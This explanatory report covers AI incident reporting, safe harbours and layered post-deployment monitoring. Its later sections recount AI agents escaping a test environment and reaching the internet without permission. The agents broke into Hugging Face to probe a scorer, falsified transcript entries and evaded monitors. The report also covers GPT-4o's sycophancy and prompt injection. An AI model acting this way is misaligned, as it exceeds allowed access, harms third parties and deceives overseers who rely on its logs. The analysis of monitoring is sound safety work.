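2. NASA staff screen the report. If it describes a crime, they send it to the Justice Department and the FAA, and if it describes an accident, to the NTSB and the FAA. In both cases they leave the names in.
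3. For any other report, they can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions. They then stamp it with the date and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. They delete everything that could identify the pilot or anyone else involved. If the report contains an urgent warning, they pass it promptly to the FAA and others who need it.
5. NASA publishes periodic findings for the public, the industry and the FAA.
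6. If the FAA learns of the altitude error from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. The pilot can produce the stamped strip to avoid a fine or a suspended licence.

The pilot escapes the penalty only if four conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or any sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must also have filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

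The FAA cannot use the report against the pilot, but it can use radar data or a controller's complaint about the same flight. Filing therefore gives the FAA no new evidence and may save the pilot's licence. AOPA says pilots often file for this reason. The selfish motive does no harm, since NASA still gets the information.

The immunity was once broader. In the 1970s the FAA came to believe that it could not enforce its rules properly while reports gave so much protection. The aviation community immediately opposed a proposal to narrow the immunity, and the present conditions are a compromise. They also depend on NASA keeping its promise of confidentiality, which the FAA says NASA has never broken.

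Copying the design of aviation's reporting system does not guarantee success. NASA also runs a similar system for US railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The FAA, by contrast, had involved the aviation industry early on.

### Which features suit AI companies?

A neutral recipient would be the easiest feature to copy. The federal guidance of October 2026 already invites companies to share control incidents and near misses with NIST, NSA and CISA. NIST is closest to NASA's position because it writes standards and does not punish anyone. CISA is less neutral because it will soon administer a mandatory reporting rule.

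Removing names from reports would do little to keep the developers themselves anonymous. Thousands of pilots could have made the same altitude error, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A report that agents had escaped a cybersecurity test and attacked a platform for sharing models would point to OpenAI even with every name deleted. Removing enough detail to hide the company would also remove much of what other developers could learn from.

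There are enough hospitals and other deployers for anonymity to work, provided that reports still name the product. Other hospitals cannot act on a warning about "a triage chatbot" unless they know which one. Engineers at AI companies could also benefit from a confidential channel, though their employer might recognize a small team from the description of an unusual experiment.

The conditions for avoiding a penalty would need rewriting for AI developers. A developer may run millions of agent sessions, far more than the number of flights a pilot makes, and a violation found in any one of them could exclude the company from protection for five years. The ten-day reporting limit would suit companies better, particularly because it runs from when the reporter should have known of the violation, so a developer could not extend its deadline by failing to read its own logs.

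Wei and Heim have broader doubts about the aviation model. AI developers compete in ways that discourage sharing, and their products cause harm in many industries at once. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. The close cooperation that made aviation reporting work could also give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

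The FAA's reporting arrangements for companies may be a better model for AI developers than its arrangements for pilots. Under the policy described in *AC 120-66C*, the agency forgoes enforcement when an organisation detects its own violation, discloses it and promptly corrects it. The policy does not hide the company's identity. Under a similar policy, a developer could not get protection by reporting a fault and leaving it in place.

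### Safe harbour or full liability?

A safe harbour limits the penalty or liability of those who report promptly and in good faith. The argument for one is that people say they would report more, though what they would actually do is less certain. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents.

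Fines alone may not be enough to get companies to report. Suppose an incident would bring a company $10 million in claims if it became known, and the penalty for hiding it is $1 million. Reporting would certainly cost the company $10 million, while hiding the incident would cost $11 million only if somebody found out. A company that cared only about money would report if the chance of discovery were above 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. Raising the penalty to $10 million would lower that threshold to 50 per cent. A safe harbour that halved the claims against companies that report would lower it to about 45 per cent, with the penalty still at $1 million.

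But that safe harbour would take $5 million from the people the company had harmed. A government can avoid this by waiving only its own penalties. That is often enough to get a pilot to report, because the licence is the main thing a pilot could lose. An AI company may worry more about private lawsuits, lost customers and prosecutors in other jurisdictions. If federal agencies promised leniency, as officials reportedly recommended in November 2026, California could still sue.

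A more promising compromise is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. A court could not use the company's report as evidence, but the injured patient could still obtain the chatbot's logs and the hospital's records. The patient's claim would be no weaker than if the company had not reported. Reporting would still carry some risk for the company, because a lawyer could use even an inadmissible report to work out where to look for evidence.

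*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting framework. For a voluntary framework, it also suggests that developers pay a sum before joining and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. This kind of bond would give them a reason to keep reporting without reducing compensation for anyone harmed, but a company that expected to have a lot to report could decline to join.

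### GovAI's recommendations and the case against them

In September 2026, GovAI published seven recommendations for state and EU rules. Its starting point was that the public had learned of the year's incidents from researchers, companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The table pairs each recommendation with a problem it would address.

| Recommendation | Problem |
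|---|---|
| Make reporting of near misses mandatory | The Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Many of the 2026 incidents happened in tests |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Voluntary investigations were limited in scope and left important questions open |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source | A victim may not know whose agent entered its systems |
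| Specify what data developers must preserve | Companies may delete logs, or avoid creating them |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Frank reports create legal risk |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that they are carried out and share the lessons | Nothing in the EU's rules makes developers routinely share what they learn |

Several of these measures support one another. A safe harbour is less likely to weaken investigations if the law already requires the company to keep its logs. Tracing AI agents makes an incident harder to hide. In the calculation above, this raises the chance of discovery, which makes reporting worthwhile without a larger fine or a smaller payment to victims.

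Experience in aviation suggests that authorities can manage a large number of reports, although critics can argue that mandatory near-miss reports would flood them. ASRS has received around 40,000 reports a year on average, and fewer than 20 per cent enter its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. By comparison, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, according to Schwab and colleagues. But agents could generate far more reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) envisages agents filing reports themselves, and says such a system would need filters against floods of spurious ones. A company could also hide one serious event among thousands of trivial ones.

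An authority could reduce the number of reports by accepting one for each fault, with a count of how often the fault occurred, instead of one for each event. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests matching the amount of paperwork to the severity of the incident. A near miss might need only a paragraph, with more detail if the authority asked for it. The risk of receiving too many reports is a reason to narrow the reporting criteria and shorten the form, but with these limits in place it is a weak reason to exclude near misses altogether.

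The objection that a safe harbour would protect negligence is harder to answer. Aviation excludes deliberate violations, but a company's failures are often neither deliberate nor innocent. OpenAI did not instruct its agents to attack Hugging Face, yet California alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. A rule that protected every unintended incident would cover that case and weaken the incentive to build safeguards. Legislators could withhold protection from companies that ignored an earlier warning, hid evidence or failed to fix the fault. They could also leave victims' claims unaffected. GovAI's proposal to test safe harbours in a pilot is sensible, since nobody yet knows how much they would increase reporting by AI companies.

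Confidential reporting can also hide danger from the people exposed to it. Wei and Heim point out that manufacturers of other products have used protective orders and confidential settlements to hide defects from the public. AI companies already share some information privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement between Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but how they use it is unclear. Outsiders cannot tell whether a warning reached every company that needed it, and hospitals are not party to the agreement.

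Much of this secrecy is avoidable, because customers mostly don't need the details that create legal risk for a company. In the triage case, an authority could keep confidential the provider's account of what its engineers knew, and still publish the product's name, the affected versions and a warning that staff should assess older women's chest pain themselves.

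## How can deployed models be monitored continuously?

A provider can warn hospitals about a faulty triage chatbot only after somebody notices the fault. Nobody can read every conversation on a service that handles millions a day, so providers run light checks on all of them and more intensive checks on a few.

### The layers, from seconds to weeks

The fastest layer is the real-time classifier, a program that reads a conversation as it happens and estimates whether it breaks a rule, such as a ban on helping with weapons. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each for one type of harm. If a classifier flags a conversation, the company can add instructions that steer the model's answer, or stop the answer. Classifiers have to be fast and use little compute because they run on all traffic while users wait.

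Flagged conversations then go to a slower, more accurate check. Sidhu and colleagues describe providers using heavier classifiers for this, with people reviewing the remaining alerts. Anthropic's earlier system for blocking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons increased computation by 23.7 per cent. In the newer system, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a small program reads the model's internal calculations during every exchange, and a stronger classifier judges only the exchanges that this program flags. This cut the extra computation to about 1 per cent, and over a month of real traffic the system refused only 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. Both stages run during the conversation, but a provider can also send flagged cases to a reviewer hours later.

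Periodic analysis of logs can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for this. An AI model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description of each group for analysts to browse. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the categories with 94 per cent accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. The tool helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, which was hard to spot from individual requests.

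The fourth layer is a fixed test, in which the provider regularly asks the live system the same questions and compares the answers. For the triage chatbot, the provider could submit the same invented patients each week, with identical symptoms but different ages and sexes. This can reveal that an update has changed the chatbot, but not that real patients have started to describe their symptoms differently, because the test questions stay the same. The provider also has to decide how far a score may fall before someone investigates, and practitioners told Rao and colleagues that such baselines and thresholds are often missing.

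User complaints are usually the slowest layer of monitoring and the hardest to interpret, but a user may know what happened after the conversation ended, which the provider's software does not record. In the triage case, the conversation in which the chatbot ranks a woman with a heart attack as non-urgent is polite and breaks no rule, so a classifier trained to find forbidden content would miss it. The error becomes visible only when a doctor makes the diagnosis. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the correct answers needed to check a live system are often late, expensive or unavailable.

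### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, or 100 a day. A detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. A second, independent stage checks everything the detector flagged. It also catches 90 per cent of the harmful conversations that reach it and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

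| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations in a day | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second stage | 81 | About 100 |

After the first stage, fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real, even though the detector is right about 99.9 per cent of harmless conversations, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber the real cases. At three minutes per alert, the provider would need about 63 reviewers working eight-hour days. After the second stage, nearly half the alerts are real and reviewing them takes about nine hours in total. However, the second stage misses nine more real cases, on top of the ten that the detector had already missed.

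A provider can recover some of those by loosening the first stage, since a false alarm there only sends the conversation to another check. A first-stage detector that caught 99 per cent of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones would leave about 89 real alerts and 1,000 false ones after the second stage. Catching eight more real cases would justify 900 more false alerts if the harm were help with a biological weapon, but probably not if it were rude language.

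The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the two stages make unrelated mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a crime novelist's questions about poison, for example. If the second stage wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the harmless conversations that reached it, reviewers would get 2,000 false alerts a day. Anthropic found that its internal check and its external classifier each caught things the other missed, which is a good reason to build the stages differently.

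A provider also has to check whether its detector catches 90 per cent. It can plant conversations known to be harmful and count how many the detector flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 83 and 95 per cent for harms like the planted ones, but could be much lower for kinds of harm nobody thought to plant. In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to validate their monitors and work with independent auditors and evaluators.

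### Reading conversations at random

Random review can find harms that the detector misses, because every conversation has the same chance of selection. It is a poor way to find rare harms, though. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no harmful conversation is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, so a provider would have to review about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person.

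An AI reviewer would be far cheaper. At the price of the Clio run, summarising 300,000 conversations would cost about $150. But false alarms would again be a problem. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations, it would produce about 300 false alerts in a sample that contains, on average, three harmful conversations.

Random review works much better for common faults than for rare ones. A sample of about 300 conversations is usually enough to catch a fault that occurs in 1 in 100. For rare faults, reviewers should concentrate on suspicious conversations. In the example above, reading 1,000 of the detector's roughly 10,000 alerts would turn up about nine harmful conversations. It is still worth reviewing a small random sample of the conversations it didn't flag, because they might reveal a common problem the detector wasn't designed to find.

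### What people notice before the monitors do

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much automated monitoring misses. It analysed incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, raised 38.3 per cent of them, compared with 13.7 per cent in other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0 per cent of the incidents that automated monitors raised, compared with 3.8 per cent in the other services.

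The gap exists partly because the services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software. The study also counts service faults, which differ from AI incidents. Most of the severe cases that Chen and colleagues examined closely involved slow performance or failed deployments, and only 14.5 per cent involved bad output or faulty content filters. But users often had to report the bad output, so people, rather than monitors, might report an even larger share of incidents in which a chatbot gives harmful advice. Nobody knows how many incidents both people and monitors missed.

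Complaints are more useful if someone counts them. Suppose a hospital group receives an average of 20 complaints a week about its chatbot. Even if nothing changes, the number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 if complaints arrive independently. A common rule is to investigate any week more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means 34 or more complaints. That rule catches a sudden jump but can miss a modest, lasting rise.

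A cumulative-sum chart, a method from factory quality control, adds up small excesses over time. The analyst picks a reference value, here 25, halfway between the usual 20 complaints a week and the 30 that would be worth catching. Each week, the analyst adds any complaints above 25 to a running total, or subtracts the shortfall, without letting the total drop below zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 10.

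| Week | Complaints | Difference from 25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 29 | +4 | 6 |
| 3 | 31 | +6 | 12 (alarm) |

The chart signals in the third week, although no single week comes near 33.4. If the average stayed at 20, these settings would produce a false alarm only once in several years.

Complaints can rise enough to set off an alarm even if the chatbot has not got worse. The number of patients may have grown, so the hospital group should count complaints per thousand conversations. A news story about the chatbot can also prompt people to complain about problems they would otherwise have ignored. Complaints can also miss problems, since patients who don't know that an AI system ranked them will not complain about it.

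### Two failures that tests missed in 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced negative emotions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Its behavior felt slightly off to some expert testers, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

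OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery before the rollback.

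The early trial was badly suited to detecting this fault because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the kind of approval it had trained the model to win. Thumbs-down ratings might have fallen. Written complaints were more informative because users could explain that the praise itself was the problem.

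Anthropic took much longer to find the cause of a problem that summer. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse. The first appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong type of server. Users began to complain early that month, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, one of which could put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the first bug much more widespread, affecting 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix for that bug on 4 September, 30 days after it appeared.

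Anthropic's tests missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs' effect on test scores may also have been too small to distinguish from chance. A bug that affects 0.8 per cent of requests can lower a score by at most 0.8 percentage points, and chance alone commonly moves the score by about one point on a 1,000-question test where the usual score is 90 per cent. A longer test would help, but only if it ran on the same servers as real traffic, since a separate test server would never misroute a request. The company has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

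The difference in speed is understandable, because OpenAI's update reached everyone within two days and changed the tone of ordinary conversations, while Anthropic's bugs overlapped and each produced different symptoms on different platforms. A cumulative-sum chart might have helped in early August, when complaints were rising but still looked like noise. Separate charts for each model and platform would have made the pattern clearer, but they would also have produced more false alarms. If each of a hundred charts gave one false alarm every five years, together they would give one about every two and a half weeks.

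### Who can see what?

| | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Conversations on its own service, model versions, the model's internal calculations | What happened to people afterwards |
| Deployer | How staff use the answers, local complaints, outcomes such as diagnoses | The model's internals, or the same fault at another deployer |
| User or patient | Their own conversation and its consequences | Whether others had the same problem, and sometimes whether AI was involved |
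| Authority | Reports from many organisations, and information it can demand | Daily use, and incidents that nobody reports |

A cloud company may host the model that a provider develops and a deployer uses. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of a model that the French company Mistral developed and Microsoft hosts. The host processes the conversations, but its customers expect it to keep those conversations private.

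Each monitoring task should go to whoever holds the relevant information. In the triage case, the provider should run the fixed tests and check every update, while the hospitals compare rankings with diagnoses and send the results back. Patients need an easy way to complain, and an authority should look for the same fault across different companies' products. In practice, the division of work is unsettled. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held in 2025 were still asking who should monitor and who should act on a problem. In November 2026, NIST still listed both monitoring and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

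Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that six explicitly described monitoring their models' output, while the other five were vague about it. Only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA, explicitly described ways to trace output after it had left their systems. Companies may do more than they publish, but a hospital choosing a supplier can rely only on the published policies and its contract.

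### Monitoring plans in EU law

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a monitoring plan and collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The data can come from deployers, whom Article 26 requires to monitor the system in use. The provider collects it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, so the duty covers more than serious incidents. Article 72 is in the same chapter as the duty to report those incidents, and its start date is unclear for the same reason. The triage provider probably has no enforceable duty under it before December 2027.

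The Act doesn't specify how many conversations a provider must check or how large a rise in errors should trigger an investigation. The EU's Medical Device Regulation is more exact about trends. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not serious individually, if the increase could substantially change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. They must state in advance how they will detect such an increase and over what period. They could use a cumulative-sum chart, for example. If the triage chatbot counts as a medical device, this rule could bring a run of minor ranking errors to an authority's attention before anyone suffered serious harm.

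AI providers could choose an error-rate threshold in advance, without waiting for a law to require it. This would make it harder to explain away a later rise in errors. Setting the threshold is harder for a chatbot that changes every few weeks than for a device with a stable design, because each update may change the expected error rate.

### What governments could collect

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should take an active part in monitoring, because companies have little incentive to publish what they know and outside researchers mostly lack access to it. They want governments to connect information about how people use AI with information about its effects. For example, usage data might show that many employers screen job applicants with the same few AI systems. A bias in one of those systems could shut the same people out of jobs across an industry, and no single employer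 would notice.

The data they suggest requesting include:

- the number of users and the total volume of use
- use by industry and region
- the purposes for which people use an application
- how far applications can act through tools such as a web browser
- how often a model is unavailable

Figures on the volume of use would be especially valuable for incident reporting because they measure exposure. Fifty incidents in a billion conversations and fifty in a million look identical in a list, but the rate is a thousand times higher in the second case.

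Governments could begin by asking companies to share these figures voluntarily, as payment firms share aggregated data with Britain's statistics office. Stein and colleagues warn that this approach depends on goodwill and may yield the most information from the most cooperative companies. They see a model for AI in British law, which allows the statistics office to make some business surveys compulsory.

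Companies can reasonably object that figures by industry would show competitors where to find customers. Publishing only totals across several companies would reduce this problem, though less so in a market with a few large providers. But an authority that promises complete secrecy may end up protecting a company's commercial interests over public safety. Governments also need staff who can analyse the data. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a few data points, checking whether they are useful and then asking for more.

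### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans, so monitoring can itself do harm. To reduce this risk, Clio instructs the model that summarises each conversation to leave out private details, shows analysts only groups of conversations from enough different accounts, and uses another model to remove any group description that still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the descriptions that remained. They acknowledge that a system producing free text cannot easily offer the formal privacy guarantees that some statistical methods provide. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker could extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

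The minimum group size makes rare harms harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* gives the example of a tool that discards any group with fewer than 50 conversations. If 1 conversation in 100,000 involves a certain harm, a million conversations would contain about ten cases, and the tool would discard the group even if it contained all ten. Reaching 50 would take about 5 million conversations. Tools like Clio therefore suit the study of widespread behavior, and a provider needs another method for rare events.

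Privacy rules also slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025. Its engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they struggled to find examples of the bugs. Looser access would have helped them, but it would have reduced the privacy of millions of people whose conversations had nothing to do with the bugs. Anthropic decided to build better tools for investigating the feedback that users choose to send. Stein and colleagues similarly mention asking users to donate their conversations for research. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, and people with the most sensitive problems are probably the least likely to volunteer.

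In the triage case, much of the monitoring could happen without patients' names leaving the hospital. Each hospital could count how many people with chest pain the chatbot ranked as non-urgent and how many of them turned out to have had a heart attack, broken down by age group and sex. The provider would receive only the counts and could add them up across hospitals. Very small counts might still identify someone in a small town, so the hospital could combine those over a longer period before reporting them. The hospital would also have to keep the underlying records securely for a while, in case the totals showed a problem and an investigator needed the records.

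### Models that no provider watches

Much of this monitoring depends on conversations passing through the provider's computers. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machine, where the developer cannot see conversations, block harmful answers or force users to install a correction. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

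The size of the gap depends on where people run the model. Stein and colleagues point out that if a business runs it on rented cloud servers, the cloud company could still collect some information on its use. Nobody can do this when thousands of people run copies on their own hardware. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used locally run models to show that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A provider's classifier could not stop such a worm, because the models would not be running on the provider's servers.

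Marking a model's output to make it traceable is of limited help, because hostile users can easily remove the marks from text, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. Monitoring therefore falls to deployers, the platforms where the output appears and the people it affects. A hospital that ran its own copy of an open-weight triage model would have to do the provider's share of the monitoring as well as its own, and many hospitals lack the staff.

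Open weights make monitoring easier because the hospital's copy doesn't change unless the hospital changes it, and outside researchers can test an identical copy without asking permission. If the researchers found that the model underrated chest pain in older women, they could publish the test for every other hospital to run. They would not know which hospitals used the model, so a public warning might be the only way to reach them.

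Closed models can have a similar gap. Tamkin and colleagues' published analysis excluded business customers, customers who connect their own software to Claude, and customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to keep their data. A company that built a triage chatbot on Claude would fall into one of these groups. Anthropic's other safeguards might still cover the chatbot, but they mainly target misuse, which doesn't include wrong rankings. The company would need its own way to detect such errors, with help from the hospitals that see the patients.

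## What happens after an incident is reported?

Once a report arrives, somebody has to judge how urgent it is, save the evidence, find the cause, fix it, warn the people affected and share what was learned. NIST, NSA and CISA cover these steps in ten practices for AI agents. All ten are voluntary, though some laws require parts of them.

| Stage | Federal practices (voluntary) | Where a law also applies |
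|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational and staff readiness | California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover incident response |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | The EU requires monitoring of high-risk systems, probably from December 2027 |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate and correct serious incidents, probably from December 2027 |
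| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | None of the main AI laws has a specific rule on this |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | The EU and California require notice to government of a few kinds of incident, and New York will from January 2027; data-protection law may require notice to people whose data leaked |

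The triage chatbot isn't an agent in the agencies' sense, but its provider would need to take much the same steps.

### Deciding how serious it is

The agencies advise companies to set criteria and severity scores before anything goes wrong, but they offer no common scale and list severity scoring as future work. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), each chemical company likewise decides which combinations of consequence and frequency call for a formal root-cause analysis and which need only a lighter review. Under a rule like this, the March near miss would get a formal investigation because, although nobody was hurt, the next patient could die and the fault could recur whenever an older woman reported chest pain.

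OECD guidance on hazardous substances recommends investigating every incident, which an AI provider with millions of conversations a day could hardly do. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and reserve deeper investigation for the most serious.

The most urgent decision is whether to stop the system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule the company adopted after the break-in. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation may also suspend far more than it needs to if it can't tell how far an incident extends. The first hospital could avoid this by taking only chest-pain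 cases away from the chatbot.

OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop its agents. In late May 2026, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out a software service that the agents shared. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, so they handled the outage as a narrower security problem. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had the message board and internet access again, and within days they broke into Hugging Face.

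### Preserving the evidence

An investigator may need the logs months later, and agents can damage them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the records available to METR's inquiry into the break-in. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

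Shutting a system down can also make evidence unavailable. OpenAI quarantined the research model that had driven most of the attack, and told the investigators that even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators so could not rerun the events with one condition changed, which is often the best way to test a suspected cause. Keeping a copy for supervised experiments might have solved this, although a company would understandably hesitate to restart a model that had just escaped its test environment.

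### Why "the model made a mistake" is not a useful cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, sorts the causes of incidents into three groups: system factors (choices in the agent's design and development), contextual factors (the conditions the agent works in) and cognitive errors (errors in its processing). Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors.

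In a prompt injection, the cognitive error is that the agent treated hidden text on a web page as an instruction. "The model made a mistake" is accurate, but it is true of almost any incident and doesn't tell an engineer what to change. The useful causes are earlier ones that the company can correct. Developers may have failed to filter what the agent reads, which is a system factor, and the agent may have had access to websites known to contain such text, which is a contextual factor.

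Workplace investigators can also be tempted to stop at human error. *Essential Incident Investigation Steps*, a chapter of a safety textbook, warns that the immediate reason for an accident will usually look like worker error, and that an inquiry that stops there will probably fail to prevent the next one. The OECD guidance treats a root cause as one that, if corrected, would prevent the same or a similar accident. For any proposed cause, an investigator can therefore ask what somebody could have changed and whether the harm would still have happened if they had.

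"The chatbot underrated chest pain" fails the first question. "The training data contained too few older women with heart attacks" passes both if adding such cases corrects the ranking. "The hospital removed the nurse who checked the queue" also passes both, and the hospital can reverse that decision the same day. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between system and context is sometimes unclear, but in practice it matters more who can make the change.

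Experiments can show which factors contributed most to an incident. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting the same kind of task. Running the model with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left those protections out of the July evaluation, so their absence is a cause it can address.

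### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

On 29 July 2026, METR and OpenAI agreed on terms for an investigation into the break-in. METR took no payment. The investigators were Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data.

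The investigators had unusually good access for outsiders. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions at some length. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a weaker motive. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. These agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by the wrong method. Agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway, partly because they thought it would help the other agents. OpenAI later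 explained that its scorer never checked the method, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

Giving agents a way to report an impossible task and stop might have removed the motive, which better protection for the answers would not have done. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. It is now training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken.

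This account of the motive relies on the agents' written reasoning, and mostly on other AI agents' reading of it, because people could not read so much material in six days. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied but were not confident they would have noticed. Individual anecdotes deserve more caution than the broad conclusion, which seems sound since OpenAI also reported that agents continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer.

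The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned corrections were adequate.

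Ezell and colleagues' three groups show where the independent evidence runs out.

| Factors | What contributed to the break-in | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive errors | Agents expected a check that the scorer did not make, and accepted requests from other agents too readily | The outside investigators and OpenAI |
| Context | Impossible tasks, a shared service within reach, and tens of thousands of agents running at once | The outside investigators and OpenAI |
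| System | Training that may have reinforced the probing of off-limits systems; missing monitors and safeguards | Mainly OpenAI |

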